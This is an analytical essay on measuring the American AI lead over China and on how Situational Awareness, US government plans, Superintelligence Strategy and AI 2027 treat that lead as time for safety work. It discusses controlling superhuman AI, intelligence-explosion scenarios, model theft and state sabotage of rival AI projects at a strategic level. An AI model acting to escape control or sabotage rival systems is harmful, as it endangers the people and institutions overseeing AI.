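# The American AI lead over China in security plans and in measurements after DeepSeek

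## What a lead is and how it is counted in months

The American lead over China in artificial intelligence is the time between US developers reaching a given level of ability and Chinese developers reaching the same level. It is also called China's lag. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier includes only released models. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the public frontier from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

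American writing on AI and national security often treats the lead over China as time that a developer can use for safety and security work. A developer needs time to test a model for dangerous abilities, to protect it from theft, or to find out why it misbehaves before building a stronger one, and a rival can use the same time to catch up. A developer that is far enough ahead can spend some months on this work and still be in front. The number of months depends on the size of the lead, and people who state that size often mean different quantities.

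### Looking back and looking forward

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had the ability that the follower has today, which anyone can work out from a list of models and dates. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability, which is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research.

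If both sides improve at the same constant speed, the two gaps are equal, but they differ when the leader speeds up. For example, a hypothetical leader might gain one point of ability a month until month 24 and two points a month after that, while a follower starts six months late and gains one point a month throughout.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
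|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 18 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 30 | 36 | 24 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 36 | 48 | 30 | 9 months | 18 months |

At month 30 the follower reaches 24 points, which the leader had at month 24, so the backward-looking gap is still six months. But the leader now has 36 points, which the follower will need another year to reach, so the leader's acceleration has already doubled the forward-looking gap.

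That result depends on the follower keeping its old speed. Suppose the leader sped up because of a training method that the follower learns at month 30. The follower then also gains two points a month and reaches 36 points at month 36, so the forward-looking gap was only six months. Much of any dispute about the future lead is therefore about whether the follower will also get whatever made the leader faster.

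Most published figures measure the lead looking backward, but a safety plan depends on the lead looking forward. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lead of four to five months. The forward-looking estimate was eleven months, counted from the April launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the date when the Chinese trend line is projected to reach that model's estimated score. More than three of those months had passed when Kimi K3 appeared, leaving fewer than eight for a safety plan to use.

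### Counting when models arrive in steps

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's new model rarely has exactly the same score as an older leading one. If the leader releases a model scoring 100 in January and one scoring 106 in April, and the follower reaches 103 in September, there are three ways to count the lead in months.

Counting from the January model, the nearest earlier one, gives eight months. This overstates the lag because the follower has already passed that model. Counting from the April model, the nearest later one, gives five months, which understates the lag because the follower has not yet equalled that model. The third way is to fit a smooth trend line to each side's models and measure the time between the lines. With only two leading models, the leader's line simply joins them. It crosses 103 in mid-February, which makes the lag six and a half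 months.

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. They have their own bias, though. The answer depends on the kind of curve the analyst picks, and a line through two years of models will hide a sudden jump by either side, so a follower that has really broken its trend looks further behind than it is.

For each date, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the leading US model was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. In effect, this counts from the first US model to exceed the Chinese score, so it tends to give short lags, and the one-point allowance shortens them a little more. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. A figure from the day before a release can be months longer than one from the day after, which is a reason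 to prefer averages.

The measured lag also depends a good deal on how "equal" is defined. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones between January and May 2026. It redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and refitted its index each time. The average lag was four months when an open model counted as equal if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these redraws, and six months when its central estimate had to be strictly higher.

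### From test scores to a scale of ability

All of these methods need to score both models on the same scale. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, provides such a scale only for a while. Good models soon score near 100% on an easy benchmark, and weak models all score near zero on a hard one. Developers also do not all run the same tests.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets round this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Two pupils who sat different papers can then go on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does the same for AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula at its centre:

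expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, measured by its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected benchmark score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly that score rises around this point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model whose ECI score improves from 140 to 145 should go from 39% to 49% on WeirdML and from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI.

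To build the index, Epoch collects scores from many models on many benchmarks and estimates the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect a model from 2023 to one from 2025 through the models in between.

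The fit does not determine the scale, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, and so does adding ten points to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which determines the other scores. Its *FAQ* explains that a score such as 140 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores.

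The fit does not use release dates, so the frontier's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption, and the rate of that rise can be used to convert points into months. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is about 1.2 points a month, so a model seven points below the frontier is roughly where the frontier was six months earlier. Models without such reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a seven-point gap would equal fourteen months.

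To get the backward-looking gap in months, divide the gap in points by the leader's recent pace; for the forward-looking gap, divide by the follower's expected pace instead. At month 30 in the invented example, the gap is 12 points. The leader has been gaining two points a month, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower is expected to gain one point a month, so the forward-looking gap is twelve months.

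The conversion from points to months is rough. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, at 161.7 points, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. That interval is about six points wide, or about five months of frontier progress. Some of the error is common to all models and cancels when two are compared, but the data still don't support stating a lag to the tenth of a month.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that no existing measure of AI ability is a true interval scale like degrees Celsius, where every unit is the same size. This is a problem for converting a gap in points into months using points per year. It matters less when counting the months between two dated models, which only requires the models to be in the right order.

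Even the ranking of models can depend on the skill tested. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model can therefore match the leader in programming but be well behind overall. The measured gap also depends on which tests are included. *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. According to Epoch AI, a plausible reason is that the makers of open models tune them more heavily for the public tests.

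### Why a gap in percent is not a gap in time

Leaderboards usually rank models by percent correct, but a five-point difference is not necessarily a smaller lag than a thirty-point one. Under the formula, expected scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same gain in ability can move a score by almost nothing or by a great deal.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, uses the same kind of scale. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task (CAISI, 2026). A model with a 50% chance of solving a task (even odds) would have a 75% chance (three to one) with 200 more points and a 90% chance (nine to one) with 400 more. The first 200 points therefore raise its success rate by 25 percentage points and the next 200 by only 15,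 although both are equal steps in ability.

Real scores also depend on the test, and a larger gain can take less time than a smaller one. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition paper. On the competition paper, OpenAI's models rose from 1% in March 2023 to 6% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a gain of five percentage points in seventeen months. o1-mini then scored 47% in September 2024 and o1 scored 73% in December, a gain of 26 points in three months.

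### Released models and internal ones

Every count so far uses release dates, but a developer has a model before the public does. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. Epoch AI says its figures may understate the true gap, partly because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

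The correction itself is simple arithmetic:

internal lead = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

A public lead of six months means an internal lead of nine months if the leader holds its models for four months before release and the follower holds its models for one. If both hold their models equally long, the internal and public leads are the same. Outsiders seldom know either holding time, so they usually estimate the internal lead from a public measurement and a guess about how long each side waits.

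### How much of the lead a delay uses up

Suppose the leader stops improving its models for a while and puts the time into safety. The follower keeps moving towards the point where the leader stopped. The lead that remains at the end is:

lead left = L − rD

If a leader with a forward-looking lead of L months stops for D months, and the follower moves at a fraction r of its normal speed during that time, the leader's remaining lead is L − rD months. A leader that only slows down keeps more. If the leader wants to be at least M months ahead when it starts again, it can stop for at most (L − M) / r months. This maximum delay is its safety slack.

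At month 30, the invented leader has a forward-looking lead of twelve months. If it stops for six months, it keeps six months of lead if the follower continues at normal speed (r = 1), nine if the follower slows to half speed (r = 0.5), and three if the follower speeds up to one and a half times normal speed (r = 1.5). If the leader wants a margin of three months, its slack is nine months in the first case, eighteen in the second and six in the third. If it mistakenly used the backward-looking gap of six months in the formula, it would calculate a slack of only three months at normal speed.

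The least certain term is r, because it depends on how the follower catches up. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people in the industry describe "months behind" as largely a matter of access. In their account, an American developer buys expert-labelled training data with one or two months of exclusivity, and Chinese developers then buy part of the same data for much less and train on it. Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. The evidence for the data resale is anecdotal, and nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes.

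Even if these channels matter a great deal, a pause by the leader would only partly stall the follower. A pause cuts off new material, but the follower can keep learning from what the leader has already released and what the leader's suppliers have already sold, until it has nearly caught up. For a lead that consists of released models, r may therefore stay close to 1 for most of the delay. It is more likely to fall when the leader has not released its best models.

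## Situational Awareness and the choice between two years and two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made an influential case for building a lead over China and then using part of it for safety. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he then launched the 165-page essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

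He defines AGI as AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he considers it strikingly plausible by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies to do AI research, which he expects would bring a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, which he thinks would be a decisive weapon. He writes about China mostly in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", but also a good deal in the chapter on security at AI companies.

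### The lead in 2024 and the lead to come

Aschenbrenner was confident that the United States was "well ahead" because American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese company had. He considered Chinese language models at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs, and wrote that some borrowed heavily from American work. The Chinese model Yi-34B, for example, seemed to have the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed.

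He does not say how many months long this lead is. The closest he comes is a footnote about Yi-Large, another Chinese model, which seemed to match GPT-4 on a chatbot leaderboard more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. This is the chapter's only dated comparison of American and Chinese models, and it measures a past gap using one model on one leaderboard.

*Situational Awareness* makes two opposite forecasts, depending on whether American labs protect their methods. If they do, it predicts that they will be years ahead. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, estimates that this advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Everyone had worked from roughly the same recipe until the leading labs recently stopped publishing their advances, so the chapter predicts that the methods of different labs and countries will diverge.

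Aschenbrenner expected the United States to lose its whole advantage if the labs stayed on the course they were on. He predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that China would then roughly match American capabilities. Anyone who cites the essay for a large American lead is citing his forecast for what would happen if the labs changed course.

### Two years against two months

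Aschenbrenner argues that the difference between a two-year lead, the essay's best-known figure, and a two-month lead could easily decide whether superintelligence goes well. He writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", while a healthy lead, "say 2 years", would give time to deal with problems as they come up. The security chapter makes the same comparison with ranges of one to two years and one to two months.

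Aschenbrenner uses the two-year and two-month leads to describe a good case and a bad one. He doesn't derive either number or claim that the United States has either lead. Similar figures elsewhere in the essay refer to other things. He writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. In a footnote to a later chapter, he expects developers to release open models a couple of years behind the frontier to spread the benefits. That is a guess about what companies will choose to release, not about how fast China can catch up.

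Aschenbrenner also does not say what a government or a company should do with a lead between two months and two years. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 was seven months, which is more than three times as long as his bad case and less than a third of his good one.

### What a hundredfold advantage is worth in time

Aschenbrenner expresses the future lead as a ratio of computing power and never converts it into months. The conversions below are calculations from his growth rates, not his own claims.

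The rates are in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, which measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a threefold increase. Algorithms had been improving at about the same rate, so that each year a developer needed only a third of the computing power to get the same result. Together the two add about one order of magnitude a year to what he calls effective compute. The time that an advantage is worth is then:

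years of lead = log₁₀(advantage) / orders of magnitude gained per year

| Pace of progress | Tenfold advantage | Hundredfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms together (1 order of magnitude a year) | 1 year | 2 years |
| His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 (5 in four years) | 10 months | 19 months |
| Compute alone (0.5 a year) | 2 years | 4 years |
| Intelligence explosion (5 a year) | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

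The advantage is best read as a lead in ability of one to two years, because a Chinese lab would be buying chips and improving its algorithms at the same time. A lab that couldn't improve its algorithms and had to catch up by buying chips would need two to four years. Since algorithms improve at the same rate as compute in his account, the advantage also represents two to four years of algorithmic research, which fits his remark that American labs would be "years ahead". A lab two years ahead in algorithms would then be only one year ahead in ability.

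This holds only if both countries have clusters of the same size. If American algorithms are ten times as efficient but China builds a cluster three times as large, the net American advantage is a little over threefold, or half an order of magnitude, and the lead shrinks from a year to about six months. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that China would outbuild the United States, so on his own view the comfortable lead was less secure than the hundredfold figure suggests.

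Later estimates support Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, which falls within their range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of prices estimated about threefold.

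But those are rates for the field as a whole, and a follower has the easier job of reproducing what already exists. A discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* includes estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16- to 26-fold a year in three bands of ability. At that pace, a follower makes up a tenfold disadvantage in nine or ten months and a hundredfold one in 17 to 20, compared with two and four years at Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms. These estimates are rough because they leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, but they suggest that converting the advantage into time at the frontier's pace overstates the lead.

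During an intelligence explosion, the ratio corresponds to a much shorter lead. Aschenbrenner expects at least five orders of magnitude of progress in one year. At five, a rival that was ten to a hundred times behind and moving just as fast would be about two and a half to five months behind. The median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI takes over the research, which would reduce the gap to two to four months.

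A rival that hasn't started its own intelligence explosion falls further behind, since the leader gains several more orders of magnitude while the rival waits. The size of the lead would therefore depend mostly on whether China could start at nearly the same time. This is why Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before the explosion begins. China could use the stolen model to start its own explosion at once, even if it had been far behind.

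### What the lead is meant to pay for

Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic about the first systems that are somewhat smarter than people, and he sees a reasonable chance that existing plans for controlling them will mostly work. He is much more worried about the months after that, when AI would be designing its own successors and their inner workings might become too strange to check. He wants developers to have extremely high confidence in their safety methods before each further order of magnitude. That might require delaying the next training run or moving much of their computing power from making models more capable to making them safe.

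Aschenbrenner's example of such a delay is six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A footnote in the security chapter repeats the figure and adds two other uses for the time: building defences after someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction, and giving human leaders time to think. The six months, like the two years, is an illustration. At five orders of magnitude a year, a delay of that length would mean giving up a roughly 300-fold gain in effective compute. Aschenbrenner had argued strongly against a general pause on AI, but here he means a delay that the leader chooses for itself at a critical moment, using up part of its lead.

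Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If the rival keeps moving at its normal speed, a six-month stop cuts a 24-month lead to 18 months, but puts a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He also suspects that China would take fewer precautions and so move faster. If it moved one and a half times as fast during the stop, the leader would lose nine months instead of six, leaving 15 of the 24.

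Situational Awareness argues that a leader would not accept falling a few months behind, because in an intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI at about the human level from AI far above it. In its scenario, the side with the better systems could shut down the other's military by hacking it, or find and destroy its nuclear forces. A government that believed this would not pause development with a rival two months behind it, however worried its scientists were.

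A treaty could let both sides slow down together, but Aschenbrenner thinks a good enough one is unlikely. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, where the first to cheat would gain an enormous advantage.

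This argument is strongest if cheating is quick and hard to see. But he estimates that the largest training cluster would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and a country could hardly hide the construction of something that size. It could much more easily hide a crash programme in existing data centres, perhaps using stolen models. How well a treaty could hold therefore depends on how much a country could do with existing computers, which he doesn't examine.

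Situational Awareness proposes an agreement with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. America would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on who may build it. The offer is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack on American data centres, since the side about to lose has a strong reason to strike first. The plan is weak here because the larger the American lead, the less China could do if the United States later broke its promise, and the less reason it would have to trust the offer.

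A national lead of two years doesn't give any one company two years, because its American competitors may be only weeks behind. Aschenbrenner notes that Western labs would have to coordinate to use the lead. This is one reason he expects, and wants, the government to bring them together in a single national project by 2027 or 2028.

### How China was supposed to catch up

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Much of his argument that China could outbuild the United States concerned chips. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, but Chinese factories had shown that they could make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the same generation that Nvidia used for its A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent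 Nvidia chip, and he argued that China could afford the difference.

His reasoning, given in footnotes, is that manufacturing, memory and packaging make up less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and that chips are 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling those production costs would therefore add less than a quarter to the total cost. He was less sure how many chips China could make, and called this a critical open question.

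He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and he thought China had the advantage there. In the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity had stayed almost flat. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also treats China as a genuine competitor because of its engineers, its energy production and, for now, its access to chips.

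Aschenbrenner thought China would get the rest by theft. Someone could explain the most valuable algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call, and Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. A finished model is a large file that can be copied. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states.

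Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, judges that Aschenbrenner was right about 7-nanometre chips, power and espionage, and about the Chinese government starting to take AI seriously. In a comment on that evaluation in March 2026, a reader called huw objected that China had not yet produced a capable AI chip and seemed at least a few years away from one. Both judgements can be right, since China did have 7-nanometre production and Aschenbrenner had allowed a few years for that production to reach a large scale.

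The prediction that China would outbuild the United States has less support. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) confirms the American half of it, finding that electricity did become the main constraint on American data centres, with gas turbines taking up to six years to arrive. But JoshYou, another commenter on Harris's evaluation, saw little or no sign of a Chinese push for ever larger clusters. JoshYou's impression was that Chinese spending on AI was tiny compared with American spending, and that the Chinese government was discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

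Washington had meanwhile become more willing to allow sales of those chips. Dubach recounts that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell them to China in return for a 25% charge, and that a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption against licensing such sales with case-by-case review. Aschenbrenner had praised the export controls and expected the government to become stricter as AI grew more important.

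There is little evidence on theft. Claude, the Anthropic model that did much of the work for Harris's evaluation, pointed to the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding for stealing chip secrets from Google. But Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, and Aschenbrenner had already cited his arrest in the essay. The conviction confirms that Chinese espionage was a real problem in 2024, but it isn't evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI breakthroughs would leak in the following two years.

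Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner was right that American methods would spread but wrong about how. In his account, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, without stealing model weights. That is plausible, but a successful theft would also look like fast imitation to outsiders, and the commenter Linch doubted that we should expect evidence of espionage to have come out by March 2026.

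Better security can stop spies, but it doesn't stop a competitor from having good ideas of its own or from training on the answers of a model that anyone can use. The security is also unfinished. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of a task force of about 40 people says it aims to give American labs the option of the highest security level within three years. If Chinese developers can make most of their progress by legal or semi-legal means, meeting Aschenbrenner's condition would preserve much less than a tenfold advantage.

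### Who graded the essay, and how

In the summer of 2025, a group of friends spent two and a half months reading the essay a couple of pages a day to assess its predictions, as one of them describes in *Retrospective Book Review* (2025). AI did much of the work in the 2026 gradings. Harris supplied the prompts and framing and had Claude search for evidence and judge each claim, and Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. The evaluation got a separate section on China only after huw complained that it had neglected the essay's central theme. Claude also wrote the detailed reply to that complaint.

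In the reply, Claude judged that Aschenbrenner's most consequential error was believing that open-source AI would fade and that secret algorithms would protect the American lead. A reader called Edison, also with Claude's help, reached the same verdict in a continuously updated scorecard. By June 2026, Edison had marked three predictions as on track, two as open and only this one as wrong. Edison marked it wrong because DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen models were about three to six months behind the frontier. The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude contributed to both. Claude's maker also has a stake in whether Chinese developers are innovating or copying.

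The word "fade" comes from the graders. Aschenbrenner wrote in the opening chapter that open-source developers would have "a much harder time competing", and he predicted in the security chapter that open and proprietary models would diverge far more. Together with his footnote about models a couple of years behind, these predictions are clear enough to test, and the measurements contradict them. Epoch AI found open models only eight to ten months behind in early 2026, even on private benchmarks, where they do worse.

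The disputes are about what the missed prediction means. huw argued that Chinese labs were merely distilling American models. Claude called this too strong, because DeepSeek had introduced real improvements in model architecture, but accepted that the evidence on distillation was mixed. Edison wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh and whether Aschenbrenner had the right mechanism but the wrong conclusion. A defender could also point out that Aschenbrenner predicted a wide gap only if the labs kept their secrets. But if a wide gap would have shown that the secrets were safe and a narrow one shows that they leaked, no measurement of the gap could count against him.

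Dubach graded the essay against evidence up to May 2026 and found that most of its forecasts about computing and energy had held up or were on track, while most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI, although some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. He also notes that Aschenbrenner's fund stood to profit from several of the policies the essay recommends.

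By 2025 some strategists thought the essay's starting point was out of date. Dan Hendrycks, who had just published a competing strategy with two co-authors, told Lawfare that competition between the United States and China had become substantially closer since the previous year, when the proposal was a "Manhattan Project" in which America would extend its lead and then build superintelligence.

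## The leads assumed in government plans and in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner's plan depended on a lead in AI models. The American government had also set goals for staying ahead of China since at least 2021, but only the goal for chips included a number, which officials soon dropped.

### Two generations of chips

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, advised Congress and the president on AI and defence. In 2021, its *Final Report* urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics, and warned that the country was losing its edge. Each generation is a step in chip manufacturing that fits more transistors on a chip.

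The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* describes the goal as a longstanding practice of American regulators, which the commission wanted to make official policy. The commission also wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, where the main toolmakers are based, to refuse by default to license exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China.

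Bob Work, the commission's co-chair, thought that the United States had a two-generation lead, but that lead depended largely on Taiwan, where many of the chips were made. WestExec, a consulting firm, quotes his warning that it could become a two-generation deficit if China absorbed Taiwan. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) added that Intel was the only American company focused on leading-edge manufacturing, and that it was struggling to keep pace.

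The commission counted in generations, which convert roughly into years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022. At that pace, two generations take between four and five years.

A country with a four-year lead in chips may have a smaller lead in AI models, because a developer with older chips can use more of them, smuggle in newer ones or write more efficient software. Schmidt said in 2021 that hardware exports were much easier to control than algorithms, which he expected to spread across borders whatever governments did. The commission's number applied only to hardware, and the commission gave no equivalent for models.

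### The largest lead possible

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the goal of keeping the United States only a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called that policy a "sliding scale" and said he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

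Under a sliding scale, regulators can let China buy newer tools each time the leading factories upgrade, so the gap stays about the same. If regulators keep the limit fixed, the gap grows with each new generation. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department announced export controls that set fixed technical limits for chips and chipmaking tools.

Sullivan's phrase described a lead in chips, though people can easily quote it as a goal for AI models. He did list AI among the technologies that mattered most. He didn't say how long the lead in chips was or should be.

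The new goal would also leave no time for safety if it were applied to AI models. A country that wants a lead of a fixed size can use any extra time for safety work, but if it wants the largest lead it can get, every month of delay is a loss, however far ahead it is. Sullivan was talking about export controls, not pauses in AI development, but later plans for AI models had no fixed target either.

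### A head start of no stated length

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) credits the United States with a "head start in AI". It warns that American developers may soon need government support to match their competitors' research spending. Its passages on American leadership don't specify the length of the head start.

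Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, was more specific about the lead in her *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024). She claimed a lead in "the most advanced AI models" and credited it to private companies, talent, chip design, capital and computing power. These are reasons to expect a lead, but they don't show how quickly China could catch up.

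The memorandum ordered a study of America's competitive advantage within 180 days, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. The suggested topics were chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power with the electricity to run it, and technology platforms. Such a study would compare the two countries' resources, so it could find a growing American advantage in computing power even while Chinese models were catching up. Officials may have had unpublished estimates of the American lead in months, since the memorandum has a classified annex on hostile uses of AI.

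The White House presented safety and leadership as helping each other. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would test new models before release if their developers agreed, and the White House argued in the memorandum that building such tests would help preserve American leadership. That may be true of a two-week test, but the memorandum's section on testing doesn't discuss what to do if a test result justified delaying a release by several months.

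The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* came out in July 2025, half a year after DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese progress front-page news. The plan calls for American dominance in AI and describes the United States as the leader in data centres, computing hardware and models, but gives no figure for the lead. It recommends fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them, alongside rapid development.

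The plan did call on CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which made measuring the gap part of a government body's job. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was one result.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, written outside government, aims for a "lasting advantage" and also doesn't specify how long it should last. But it argues that the United States can't have such an advantage until it fixes the security of its AI industry, whether or not the government starts a national project. One of its examples is that American data centres depend on key components made in China, many of which could be compromised. It warns that China could use such weaknesses both to spy on American systems and to shut them down.

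### Why a long lead might not protect anyone

The central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published the paper in March 2025 with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt's commission had called for a two-generation lead in chips four years earlier, but he now argued that a country that tried to win outright in AI would provoke its rivals to attack.

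Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country trying to build superintelligence before anyone else gives its rivals a strong reason to stop it. The country could dominate them if it succeeds and keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it loses control. They think rivals also have the means to stop the project. A rival could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

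A lead in AI gives little protection against this, because a country doesn't need good AI to fire a missile at a building. A longer lead could prompt an earlier attack, as Aschenbrenner also feared. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore don't base their strategy on a lead of any particular length. They want the United States to deter others from seeking dominance and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They also want it to make advanced chips at home, partly because of the risk to Taiwan, which had also worried Work.

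On this view, mutual fear creates the time for safety. If China and the United States can each stop the other from rushing ahead, both have to move more slowly, and the leader loses less of its lead by delaying.

A threat to sabotage an AI project can deter its developer only if the rival notices the project in time, can damage it, and is willing to risk retaliation. A threat to bomb an American data centre is hard to believe because the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, the leader might finish while a rival government was still arguing about its intelligence reports. A long lead could then protect the leader, because no rival would have a comparable system in time.

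### Six months, two months and none

A month later, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The group drew on existing trends and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. They describe the story as a forecast, not a recommendation.

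AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. It describes its scenario as much less reliable after 2026, and says that AI could progress up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than the scenario shows. The lags below are therefore informed guesses.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | China has fewer and older chips |
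| February 2027 | Not stated | China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model |
| August to October 2027 | 2 months | DeepCent does research with the stolen model |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | OpenBrain builds Agent-5 |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | OpenBrain has given up its best model |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Small, not given in months | OpenBrain uses its larger share of chips |

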